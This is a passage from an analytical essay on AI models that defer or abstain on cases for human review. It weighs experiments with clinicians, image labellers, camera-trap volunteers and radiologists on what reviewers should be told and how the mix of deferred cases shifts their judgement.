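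The "no disease" reading can account for the diagnoses, but it fits the treatments less well. In the latest figures, the share of patients who got a treatment they needed fell from 69% to 58%, while the share who got one they did not need stayed at about 40%, so the gap shrank from 29 points to 17. If clinicians had only become more reluctant to treat, they would have given fewer unneeded treatments too. Something else must have affected the treatments, unless the difference is noise. The question about what a deferral means is also evidence against this reading, but it is weak evidence, because someone can answer correctly in a quiz and still be swayed by a blank twenty minutes later.

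The scores still on the screen may also have drawn the clinicians' attention. If the tool gives a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily and the clinician may stop looking once she has found it. Psychologists call this availability bias. It could occur only where a model abstains on part of a case, so it could not occur in a design like Bondi and colleagues', where each image needs a single yes-or-no answer.

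If the visible scores drew attention in this way, clinicians might also have overdiagnosed the causes that still had scores, but they did not. For those causes, the rate of unneeded treatment was 17% in the group that saw every score and 16% in the abstention group, and the rate of wrong diagnoses was 12% in both. This is a weak test, because half of the cases with the tool had no withheld score, which would dilute any effect. Clinicians could also have neglected the cause whose score was withheld without diagnosing the others more often. A stronger test would withhold all three scores for some patients. If clinicians still missed more treatments, the visible scores could not be the reason.

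The remaining explanation is that abstention makes cases seem harder. Clinicians gave an average difficulty rating of 1.17 on a four-point scale without AI, 1.20 with wrong advice and 1.27 when the model abstained. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may switch from quick, intuitive judgement to slower analysis when a case seems harder, and cite research that links slower analysis with more diagnostic errors. But a rise of 0.10 is small, equivalent to one rating in ten moving up by one step. The median time for the whole survey was also nearly the same in the two groups, at 19 and 20 minutes. It is also hard to see why slower thinking would increase missed treatments but not unneeded ones.

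### How much weight can the result bear?

The biggest problem is that every clinician saw the three cases without AI first, so any comparison with this baseline also compares the start of the survey with the rest of it. By the later cases, clinicians may have been tired, in a hurry to finish, or used to the format.

The comparison between the two versions of the tool does not have this problem, because clinicians were randomly assigned to them. In that comparison, abstention reduced unneeded treatments from 55% to 41% and left missed treatments almost unchanged, at 42% compared with 41%. The claim that abstention makes clinicians miss more than they would alone depends on the baseline. Misses rose by about the same amount in both groups, so the cause could be something the groups shared, and the position of the cases in the survey is an obvious candidate.

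There are two reasons to doubt that the order of the cases explains everything. First, some of the wrong predictions labeled sick patients as healthy, which gave the group that saw them a clear reason to miss treatments. It would be a coincidence if fatigue had raised misses in the other group by almost exactly the same amount. Second, on the predictions that both groups saw, missed diagnoses and treatments did not increase in the later cases, although correct advice may have hidden a drift toward more misses. An experiment that put the cases without AI at random points in the survey would settle the matter.

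The abstention mechanism was also unrealistically good because the researchers built it from the true answers, which no hospital would have when a patient arrives. The models of Bondi and colleagues and of Farzaneh and colleagues were right on just under 60% of the images they deferred, compared with 11% here, so a real rule would hide a lot of good advice along with the bad. This mostly affects the comparison between abstention and wrong advice, making abstention look more useful than it would be in practice. It has less effect on the comparison with no AI, because clinicians who see only the message cannot tell whether the hidden prediction was right.

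The intervals are wide partly because the tool would withhold at least one prediction for only 23 of the 45 patients. Recruiting more clinicians would not fix this, since they would judge the same 23 patients. The researchers also chose the sample size to detect a 10-point drop in diagnostic accuracy, so the study had less power to detect changes in the two error rates.

The appendix reports that some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it, although the survey's design should have prevented this. Jabbour and colleagues repeated the analysis without the second encounters, found no effect on the results and kept all the responses. They also excluded 13 people who had finished unusually quickly at an odd hour and did not reply to requests to verify their medical training. Neither problem seems large enough to produce the main findings.

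Finally, the clinicians judged written cases in an anonymous online survey and received a $50 gift card for taking part. On a ward, a clinician who is unsure about heart failure can order another test, ask a colleague or see how the patient responds to treatment. Those options might catch some of the missed treatments, though time pressure might also add to them.

### An experiment in which delegation seemed to help

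Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found in *Human-AI Collaboration* that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI model chose which cases to delegate to them. The final sample was 196 people, recruited online to identify objects in distorted photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a dog, an aeroplane or a boat.

The model used the approach of Raghu and colleagues, delegating an image when it estimated that a person was more likely than the model to classify the image correctly. It learned to predict people's answers by training on labels that other online workers had given without AI.

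After three practice images, each participant labelled 20 more under one of three conditions:

- In the announced condition, participants labelled images that the model had delegated, and knew it. Between these, they also saw five images with a note that the AI had already labelled them.
- In the hidden condition, participants labelled images from the same delegated pool but heard nothing about a model.
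- In the human-alone condition, participants labelled images drawn at random from the whole test set.

| | Announced | Hidden | Human alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The model alone would have been right on 60% of the delegated images. Together, the model and the people it delegated to reached 80.0% accuracy across all images, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. Under the team-accuracy formula, these figures imply that the model delegated about 17% of the images, and that the 4.2-point gain came from people being 24.5 points more accurate than the model on those images.

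The selection of images alone could produce the whole 17-point difference between 67% and 84%, so the difference does not show that delegation made anyone better at recognising objects. The human-alone group labelled a random mix of images, while the other two groups labelled images the model had picked because people were likely to get them right. If people's accuracy is 84% on the delegated images and 67% overall, it must be about 64% on the images the model kept.

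The relevant comparison for the unchanged-reviewer assumption is between the announced and hidden conditions, because those groups worked on the same pool. Their accuracy differed by 0.8 points, well within chance. Assuming about 65 people in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from 3 points worse with the announcement to 5 points better. Even a 3-point drop would lower the accuracy of the whole flow by only about half a point. So in this task, knowing that a model had abstained on the images made little or no difference to how accurately people labelled them.

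This comparison tests only the effect of the announcement. Both groups labelled only delegated images, so we can't tell from it whether seeing only delegated images changed their judgement. Each person in the human-alone group would have seen three or four delegated images by chance, and their accuracy on those would be the natural benchmark.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvements to self-efficacy, people's belief in their ability to do a task. In their analysis, delegation raised the score by 3.4 images out of 20. Self-efficacy accounted for only about half an image of that increase, but for most of the increase in satisfaction. However, participants rated their ability after they had labelled the images. People who have just labelled 20 fairly recognisable images will probably feel more capable and enjoy the task more, so doing well may have made them confident, rather than the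 reverse.

### Why both results can hold

The two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. In both, accuracy did not differ significantly between people who knew about the abstention and people who did not. Clinicians who knew were an estimated 7 points less accurate than those who did not, while image labellers who knew were an estimated less than 1 point more accurate. Only the estimate for image labellers was precise enough to rule out a large drop.

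| | Respiratory-failure cases | Distorted photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Selective advice | Delegation flow |
| Reviewers | 259 clinicians | 196 online participants |
| Model accuracy where it abstained | 11% | 60% |
| Human accuracy there, unaware of any abstention | 62% | 84% |
| Human accuracy where the model answered, without its help | 76% | about 64% |
| Human accuracy where the model abstained, aware of it | 55% | 85% |

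The image task differs most clearly in having no default answer, so it could not have revealed the shift that Jabbour and colleagues found. The default in a treatment decision is to do nothing, so a clinician who becomes warier will miss more patients. In the image task, participants had to say which of 16 objects each photograph showed, and mistaking a bear for a dog was no more of a miss than the reverse. If the announcement had made people warier, the accuracy score might not have changed.

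Abstention also meant something different to clinicians in the second group than to the image labellers. The clinicians normally saw the tool's scores, so when it left one out, they saw a gap beside the others. The labellers never saw predictions, so they couldn't notice one missing. They knew only that the model had labelled some images and passed others to them.

The models also abstained on different kinds of case. The image model deferred cases selected to suit people, and people were about 20 points better on those than on the rest. The respiratory-failure tool withheld predictions because they were wrong, whether or not clinicians could do better, and even without AI the clinicians were 14 points worse on those cases than on the others. An abstention therefore meant that the image labellers were more likely than usual to be right and the clinicians less likely, but nobody told either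 group this.

Separate work on image classification supports the favourable result for delegation flows, but only for total accuracy. The University of Cologne's *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which the most effective arrangement was for the AI to delegate when it was uncertain. When people chose which images to hand to the AI, the result was worse than the AI alone, because they misjudged which images were difficult for them. That is a good reason to let a model choose which cases people review, but it is not evidence of how people judge those cases.

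The hospital in the running example combines a delegation flow with a yes-or-no decision, and no experiment here tests that combination. The clinicians made yes-or-no decisions with serious consequences, but they had advice on most of them. The image labellers worked in a true delegation flow, but their task had no default answer. Neither experiment's figure can therefore simply replace the 20% miss rate of the hospital's clinician. The clinicians' results do justify recording missed and wrongly flagged tumours separately once the flow is running.

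## What should a reviewer be told about a deferred case?

The people who labelled distorted photographs knew only that a model had passed the images to them. The clinicians in the respiratory-failure study read "the model defers to you" in place of a score, and Jabbour and colleagues found that they left more patients without a needed treatment than they had without AI. Other messages are possible. For the scan that scored 0.46, the hospital could choose among these:

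| What the reviewer learns | Message on the scan |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | None; the scan arrives like any other |
| The deferral | "The model deferred this scan." |
| The prediction | "The model predicts no tumour." |
| Both | "The model deferred this scan, but predicts no tumour." |
| The evidence | "The model deferred this scan. The nodule has an irregular edge, which suggests a tumour, but contains calcium, which suggests an old infection." |

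(The hospital can also explain in advance when the model will abstain, whatever appears on each scan.)

A clinician who knows the thresholds can tell from the deferral message that the score fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Adding the prediction shows only which side of 0.5 the score fell on. For this scan, the prediction "no tumour" has a 54% chance of being right. If the message gives the prediction without saying that the model deferred, the clinician can't distinguish it from a prediction with a 95% chance of being right.

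### Four messages on camera-trap images

Bondi and colleagues compared the first four options in one experiment. They recruited 198 people online, introduced them to camera-trap images, and explained that an AI model would help with the sorting and would sometimes defer. Participants practised on ten images with the model's help, and the model had classified nine of them correctly. They then judged 80 images from the deferred pool on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with the deferral message, 20 with the prediction and 20 with both. The researchers randomised which images got which message.

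These images were hard to classify. The researchers had chosen to defer about 1% of images because that would leave people about 1,000 a month to check, which would take at most three hours instead of 302. Volunteers and the model were each right on more than 96% of the images used to tune the rule, but most of those were much clearer. For the experiment, the researchers also picked equal numbers of images that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly, so the model alone would have scored 50%.

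Participants did best when they were told about the deferral but not the prediction. They were right on 61.9% of those images, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message, a statistically significant difference. Calculated from the published averages, accuracy was about 59% with both pieces of information and about 56.5% with the prediction alone. Overall, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and showing the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both effects were also statistically significant.

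The effect of the prediction depended on whether it was right.

| Message | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 51% |
| Prediction only | 71% | 42% |
| Deferral, with or without the prediction | 70% | 51% |

Several of these figures are approximations derived from the published averages. For cases where the model was right, the paper also gives a combined figure of 66.3% for the two conditions without a prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the overall scores. The drop to 42% is clear, however. People who saw a wrong prediction and no mention of a deferral did significantly worse than chance.

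On this set of images, deferring to people who saw no message raised accuracy by 8.4 points over the model alone, and the deferral message increased the gain to 11.9 points. The message has a much smaller effect on overall accuracy because the model deferred only 1,297 of the roughly 150,000 images in the test set. An extra 3.5 points on the deferred images would be about 45 more correct answers. If a hospital deferred 20% of its scans and saw the same improvement from the message, its overall accuracy would rise by 0.7 points.

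### Why would the deferral message help?

Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants realised the images were difficult and concentrated harder. They did not collect timings, which would have helped test this. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti images also took the survey. The deferral message improved both experts' accuracy, but they responded differently to the other messages.

Part of the 3.5-point difference could come from misleading participants about the images without a message, rather than from helping them with the images that had one. Participants did not know that all 80 images came from the deferred pool. After reading "AI model deferred" on some images, they could reasonably assume that the model had not deferred the others. Those others would then look easy, and participants might give them less attention.

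The same problem affects the prediction-only condition, where a doubtful prediction looked like a confident one. Neither confusion could arise in a delegation flow where the reviewer knows that every case in her queue is deferred. Hemmer and colleagues' experiment was closer to that situation, and the announcement made almost no difference there.

So the camera-trap result is weak evidence that labeling every scan in a queue of deferred scans "the model deferred this scan" would improve accuracy. It is stronger evidence against the hospital mixing unmarked deferred scans with others. These accuracy scores also don't separate missed animals from false alarms.

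### When does a prediction do more harm than good?

Seeing the prediction increased participants' agreement with the model by about 8 percentage points. The increase was 11.6 points when they were unsure of their judgement and 4.5 points when they were confident. Deferred cases are likely to include more that people are unsure about, so reviewers who see the prediction will tend to follow the model most where it is least reliable.

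Wrong predictions could also change a larger share of people's answers. When the model was right, 66% of answers were correct without the prediction, and showing it raised that by 5.1 points out of a possible 34. When the model was wrong, 51% were correct without the prediction, and showing it lowered that by 8.7 points out of a possible 51. These are about 15% and 17% of the answers that could change, so people followed wrong predictions only slightly more readily than right ones. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than right ones raised it mainly because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same images.

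If r is the share of deferred images on which the model is right, the effect of showing a prediction without mentioning the deferral is

change in accuracy = r × 5.1 − (1 − r) × 8.7 points

At r = 50%, as in the experiment, this is a loss of 1.8 points. The model was right on 57.7% of the images it actually deferred, which would reduce the loss to 0.7 points. The break-even point is about 63%, and at 70% the prediction would add about a point. The experiment therefore somewhat overstated the harm that predictions would do in the real deferred pool. Before showing predictions on deferred cases, a developer should check how often the predictions are right on those cases, since accuracy on all cases is almost irrelevant.

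The break-even point will differ between tasks. Papenmeier and colleagues compared correct suggestions, abstention and wrong suggestions in the phrase-labelling experiment, which used selective advice. Participants labelled 20 clear phrases and 10 ambiguous ones, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", which could describe a laptop or a jacket. The researchers knew the right answers because the phrases came from people who had been describing one or the other.

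On the ambiguous phrases, participants were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 7 points more than when the software abstained. That gain was not statistically significant, but the 27-point loss from wrong suggestions was. If both estimates are accurate, suggestions would have to be right on about 79% of ambiguous phrases before showing them did more good than harm. This threshold may be higher because the software had been right on every clear phrase, which led people to trust it more and made its wrong suggestions more harmful.

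### Does abstaining cost the model people's trust?

Papenmeier and colleagues found no sign that people think less of a model when it abstains. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the software's trustworthiness at 5.72 when it abstained, 5.78 when all its suggestions were correct, and 5.88 when its suggestions on ambiguous phrases were wrong. Ratings of its competence and overall performance didn't differ significantly either.

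With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a difference of roughly half a point in trustworthiness, so it rules out a large drop in trust but not a modest one. Participants also used the software for only a few minutes.

The ratings don't show that people can judge when to trust a model. The group that got wrong suggestions gave the software the highest trustworthiness score, presumably because nobody told them which labels were right. A clinician reviewing a deferred scan may likewise not learn for months, if ever, whether it showed a tumour, which would make her opinion of the model a poor guide to whether its predictions help her.

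### What deferral wastes when the model and the person know different things

In these experiments, the software gave only an answer, based on the same image or phrase the person could see. The case for sharing more is stronger when the model has information the reviewer lacks.

Pugnana and colleagues constructed a task in which the model and the expert each know one of two facts. As a medical example, suppose an emergency patient has one of four equally common conditions, A, B, C or D. The model knows only whether the patient's vital signs are normal. The clinician has taken the patient's history and knows only whether it includes a particular symptom.

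| | No symptom in the history | Symptom in the history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal vital signs | A | C |
| Abnormal vital signs | B | D |

Suppose a patient has condition C, and the model can narrow the diagnosis to A or C, while the clinician can narrow it to C or D. Deferring the case only replaces one guess with another. If the model deferred 100 such cases, the clinician would get about 50 right. Even someone who saw both answers and always picked the right one when there was one would get only 75, assuming the model and the clinician guess independently.

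Under deferral, the clinician decides without the vital signs and the model decides without the history. Pugnana and colleagues propose a method called learning to ask, in which a second model makes the prediction by combining its own information with the expert's, which might be a test result, a note or a diagnosis. This uses both the vital signs and the history, but a model makes the final decision. A hospital that wants the clinician to decide could give the model's information to the clinician instead.

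The model's message makes a large difference to the clinician's accuracy. Suppose she sees only the model's guess. If the guess is C, it matches one of her two options, C and D, and she chooses it correctly. If the guess is A, she knows it must be wrong and guesses between C and D. Overall, she is right 75% of the time. If the message is "A or C", or simply "normal vital signs", she can always work out that the answer is C. A single guess omits one of the model's two remaining options, even though it looks more definite than the shortlist.

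Some evidence from people supports showing shortlists. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) cites a preregistered randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues in which people were more accurate with lists that varied in length according to the model's uncertainty than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Reviewers can tell from the length of a variable list how unsure the model is.

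*Should I stay or should I show?* belongs to a small body of research on choosing, case by case, what to show a person who always makes the decision. The best choice may also vary between people. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* introduces Modiste, a tool that learns from a person's errors which form of support helps them most. Its developers tested it with people on image and language tasks. Both approaches are versions of selective advice. In a delegation flow, they would be used only within the deferred pool, where there are fewer cases to learn from.

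### Reasons for and against

When a language model defers a case, it can explain the relevant evidence to the reviewer in words. Strong, Men and Noble (2024) call this guided deferral in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. Their system reads the text of medical reports, decides the clear cases itself, and defers the rest with a short note giving the best reason for a diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

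One example note was about foraminal stenosis, a narrowing of the openings through which nerves leave the spine. It said that the report described narrowing at the base of the spine that was compressing a nerve root, but never named the condition at that level. The note therefore listed stenosis as possible, with a probability of 60%. These reasons give the reader something to check against the report, which the word "stenosis" alone would not.

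The system produced two probabilities for each question, one written in the text and one calculated from the language model's internal activations. It used the second to choose which cases to defer and the average of the two to classify. Of 540 test questions about spinal reports, the 30 with the most uncertain answers went to 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds who did not specialise in spinal disorders.

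Each participant first answered without help and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer or keep it. Every participant became more accurate after seeing the guidance, and on average they also did better than the model. They were significantly more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

Suppose a participant disagrees with the model on 10 yes-or-no questions and the model is right on 7 of them, so she is right on the other 3. If she switched to the model's answer every time, her score on these questions would rise from 3 to 7, the same as the model's. To beat the model, she has to keep some of her own correct answers. On average, the participants did beat the model, so they were not simply deferring to it.

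The pilot can't show that the written reasons produced the improvement. When guidance appeared, participants learned that the model disagreed with them, saw its probability and got a second look at the question. Any of these could have helped. A fair test would give another group the second look and the probability without the reasons. The pilot also didn't test guidance on cases where the participant and the model made the same mistake. Specialists might gain less or even do worse, because they start with more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones.

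Another proposal is to have a person decide every case, with guidance from the machine. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, object that people in a deferral system may rely too much on the machine's decisions, yet get no help when it defers. In their alternative, learning to guide, the machine provides useful information but no decision. On a lung scan, for example, it might describe the nodule without classifying it. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, extend the idea to models that process both images and text, and argue that splitting responsibility between an expert and a machine is inadequate for high-stakes decisions.

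There is less evidence from people for learning to guide than for guided deferral. Banerjee and colleagues called their 2023 results on a medical diagnosis task preliminary. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) describes a later system that improved decisions "in a simulated scenario", which is weak evidence of how clinicians would use the guidance. Withholding the model's answer is also unlikely to remove automation bias. If the guidance describes every worrying feature of a nodule and none of the reassuring ones, the clinician will know what the model would have predicted.

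With guidance alone, the clinician would also still read all 1,000 scans, with more text on each. Strong and colleagues therefore combine guidance with deferral, so that people read the notes only on the difficult cases.

### What radiologists did with AI predictions

Sharing information helps only if the reviewer can combine it with what she already knows. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and 324 past patients. Radiologists always saw the chest X-ray, but the experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each finding, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The study compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

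Collaboration was promising in this setting because the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists had clinical histories that the AI did not use. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the two would be more accurate than 86% of radiologists.

In practice, showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. The uncertain cases matter most for delegation, because a rule like the hospital's would send exactly those cases to people.

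Clinical history, by contrast, reduced radiologists' average error by 4%. This suggests that reviewers benefit more from facts they don't have than from another opinion about the image.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs. It uses odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

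The AI evidence is the factor by which the prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds. An ideal reader would calculate that factor after allowing for what she already knew, and would give full weight to both the AI evidence (b = 1) and her own judgement (d = 1). In the version that best fits the data, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

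The second mistake is easier to see with numbers, all invented except b. Suppose 20% of patients have a cloudy area in the lung called an airspace opacity. A radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that this patient has one, and the AI predicts 50%. The AI's prediction alone raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of 4. With a weight b of 0.26, the radiologist multiplies her own odds by 4 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.43. If we keep d at 1 for simplicity, her estimate rises from 30% to 38%.

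That small change can reverse her decision. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, which implies recommending treatment or follow-up whenever the probability is above one third. Our radiologist had decided against treatment or follow-up, but by that standard she would now recommend it.

But suppose the AI usually predicts 70% for X-rays that look like this one to a radiologist. A prediction of 50% is then lower than she should expect, which is evidence against the finding, so she should have lowered her estimate. Instead, she counted the same shadow on the X-ray twice, once when she saw it and again through the AI's prediction.

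Giving the AI too little weight can't do this kind of harm by itself. If a radiologist adjusts an assessment in the right direction but not far enough, any resulting change in the decision will be an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI predictions |
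| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, no further than an ideal reader | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but further than an ideal reader | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Error here is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which counts as 0 or 1. The average error was 0.22. A quarter of the readings improved a good deal and the rest became somewhat worse. These changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares of the readings, which is why the radiologists' average accuracy didn't change even though they clearly used the predictions.

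### Assign the case or assist the reviewer?

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI's prediction should decide each case. They weighed the expected harm from errors against the cost of radiologists' time, about $10 a patient. For airspace opacity, if a missed finding does enough harm, the best policy involves radiologists in 51% of cases, and they decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Predictions that were confident enough helped radiologists, but the AI alone usually did even better in those cases. Radiologists did better without seeing uncertain predictions.

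The policy with the fewest harmful errors also saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per case, compared with having them read every case unaided. Showing radiologists the predictions would not have produced that saving, because they took about 4% longer with predictions than without.

This is a serious objection to showing predictions on deferred cases, and it comes from professionals doing a realistic version of their job. In the earlier fact-checking experiment, showing predictions on uncertain cases added almost nothing either.

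The objection applies less clearly to evidence or reasons. The radiologists saw probabilities, but not what in the X-ray had produced them. A note that pointed to the shadow might help a radiologist recognise that she had already taken it into account, or it might make the shadow seem more important. The pilot by Strong and colleagues can't settle this, because its participants were not specialists and read the same reports as the language model. Agarwal and colleagues say that their finding may not hold for generative AI.

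Better training might also change what reviewers should be told. If radiologists combined the information correctly, the best policy would give many more cases to radiologists who see the AI's predictions. In the study, 48% of radiologists already did better on average with the predictions. But short instructions are probably not enough, because the radiologists had seen 50 example patients with the AI's output and passed a comprehension test before they started.

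For the lung scans, the evidence favours telling the clinician that the model deferred but not what it predicted, and giving her any relevant facts she would not otherwise see, such as a previous scan. The evidence is strongest for leaving out the prediction. It is weaker for the deferral message, because the message's effect varied between experiments.

The calculation that favours assigning cases over assisting reviewers relies on the unchanged-reviewer assumption, because its figures for radiologists' accuracy without AI come from sessions in which they read an ordinary mix of X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the cases could change what radiologists expect of the ones they receive, and leave that question to later work.

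## Does the mix of deferred cases change how people judge them?

In the hospital example, 20% of the scans the model defers show a tumour, compared with 10% of all scans and 7.5% of those it keeps. So before the clinician looks at a deferred scan, it is already twice as likely as the average scan to show a tumour.

A different mix doesn't necessarily change how she judges each scan. But in several experiments, people's judgments shifted with how common each answer was, and not always in the same direction.

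### Why the deferred pool has a different mix

A model is usually less confident about a class when it was trained on few examples of it. Pesenti and colleagues measured how this affects deferral, using a model trained to detect pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung, on chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training images showed one. The researchers tested three rules, each set to defer 10% of the images. One used only the model's confidence, one compared that confidence with a person's likely error, and one was learned during training.

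The rules deferred 48.3%, 46% and 38.1% of the pneumothorax images, respectively. If deferral had not depended on class, they would have deferred about 10% of these images too.

We can work out what this does to the pool. The share of positives among deferred cases is

share in the caseload × share of positives deferred ÷ deferral rate

For the rule based on confidence alone, that is 3.21% × 48.3% ÷ 10%, or about 15.5%. In 10,000 images, the numbers would look like this:

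| | Images | With pneumothorax | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred | 1,000 | 155 | 15.5% |
| Kept | 9,000 | 166 | 1.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 321 | 3.2% |

As an illustration, if pneumothorax was as common in the test images as in the training images, a deferred image is more than eight times as likely as an image the model keeps to show one. Deferral is therefore evidence about the diagnosis, even if reviewers never see the model's prediction.

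But a reviewer can't simply add that evidence to her own reading. The model may have deferred the image because of a faint line at the edge of the lung that she has already taken into account. She would then be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did with AI predictions.

Although the rules deferred far more than their share of the rare class, about 85% of the deferred images in the illustration are still normal, so the pool is more evenly split than the caseload. A more lopsided pool can arise when a class is rare in the training data but common among the cases the model is later used on. Pesenti and colleagues created this mismatch by removing images of one class from the training set and retraining the model. With pictures of galaxies, that class then rose from about half of the deferred images to about 90% under two of the rules, and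 from 46% to 67% under the rule that compared confidences. With tweets, about 90% of the deferred items came from one class under all three rules. A hospital could end up with a similar pool if it bought a model trained where a disease was rare and used it where the disease was common.

### Galaxies in lopsided pools

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether a lopsided pool affects people's judgement by asking 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxies as smooth (fading evenly from the centre) or non-smooth (having spiral arms or other visible structure). The participants knew that an AI model had deferred these images to a person, but they did not know how many of each kind to expect and received no feedback on their answers.

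One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. The researchers drew all the images from the same two sets of 135, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from some galaxies being harder than others.

| Pool | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
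| Half smooth | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | 65% | 66% |

(The 78% and the 65% for non-smooth galaxies are calculated from the published averages.)

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common. The difference between 72% and 79% could be due to chance, but the other differences within each kind were statistically significant.

The paper also reports that the pool had no significant main effect on accuracy (p = 0.735), even though accuracy in the last column drops by about 10 points. The test gives both kinds of galaxy equal weight, and with that weighting the three groups scored about 75%, 74% and 72%. Overall accuracy fell because participants in the lopsided pools gained accuracy on 10% of their images and lost it on the other 90%. The effect of the pool was significant (p = 0.007) in a model that ignored the kind of galaxy.

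Overall accuracy matters more to an organisation that uses deferral. If people had judged each galaxy as they did in the balanced pool, they would have scored about 73% in the mostly smooth pool and 77% in the mostly non-smooth one. They scored 8 and 11 points lower. If a system defers 10% of cases, a loss of that size would lower total accuracy by about 1 point, which could be a large part of the gain from deferral.

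These pools differed somewhat from what a model would have produced. The researchers removed poor images and any on which fewer than 60% of earlier volunteers agreed, so the galaxies were probably clearer than in a real deferred pool. They chose the 90–10 split to match earlier psychology experiments. A pool that is 70% smooth might have a much smaller effect.

### A moving threshold

People can make more errors on one class because they find the two classes harder to tell apart, or because they have become more willing to give one of the answers. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these causes. Suppose a viewer judges how much structure each galaxy seems to have and answers "non-smooth" when the amount exceeds her threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she will recognise more non-smooth galaxies but also mislabel more smooth ones.

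How well she can tell the two apart has its own measure, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of non-smooth galaxies she labels correctly, and the false alarm rate is the share of smooth ones she calls non-smooth. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0.

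Participants could tell smooth and non-smooth galaxies apart about equally well in all three pools. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a d′, a measure of this ability, of 1.4 in the balanced pool, 1.4 in the mostly smooth pool and 1.2 in the mostly non-smooth pool. The mix mainly changed participants' threshold, so that they needed less evidence to report whichever kind was rare. They called 28% of smooth galaxies non-smooth in the balanced pool, 38% when non-smooth galaxies were rare and 21% when they were common.

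Their answers were also closer to an even split than the galaxies were. In the pool where 90% were smooth, they answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. With the threshold from the balanced pool, they would have done so about 67% of the time.

### Two opposite predictions

Most earlier research on rare targets would have predicted the reverse. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) described what psychologists now call the prevalence effect, in which people who rarely see a target require more evidence before reporting one, and so miss a larger share of them. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared 50% of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the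 time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect among radiologists in a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload, in which about 1% of women had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12%. They also wrongly flagged 27% of the women without cancer in that session, compared with 20% in the clinic, although this difference was not statistically significant.

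Besides the mix, the session differed in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. By my rough calculation above, their d′ would rise from about 1.4 to 1.8, which suggests that they were also better at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the session. A change in threshold would not explain that part of the improvement.

Pesenti and colleagues explain their opposite result with the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered "B" to five questions in a row may doubt the next "B" because the run doesn't look random, and switch to an answer she thinks less likely. Similarly, a reviewer who has called twelve galaxies in a row smooth may start looking for a spiral arm. The long run shifts her threshold, so she needs less evidence to give the other answer.

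As a check, the researchers looked only at the images on which participants changed from their previous answer. In both lopsided pools, but not in the balanced one, the change was less likely to be correct after a longer run of identical answers.

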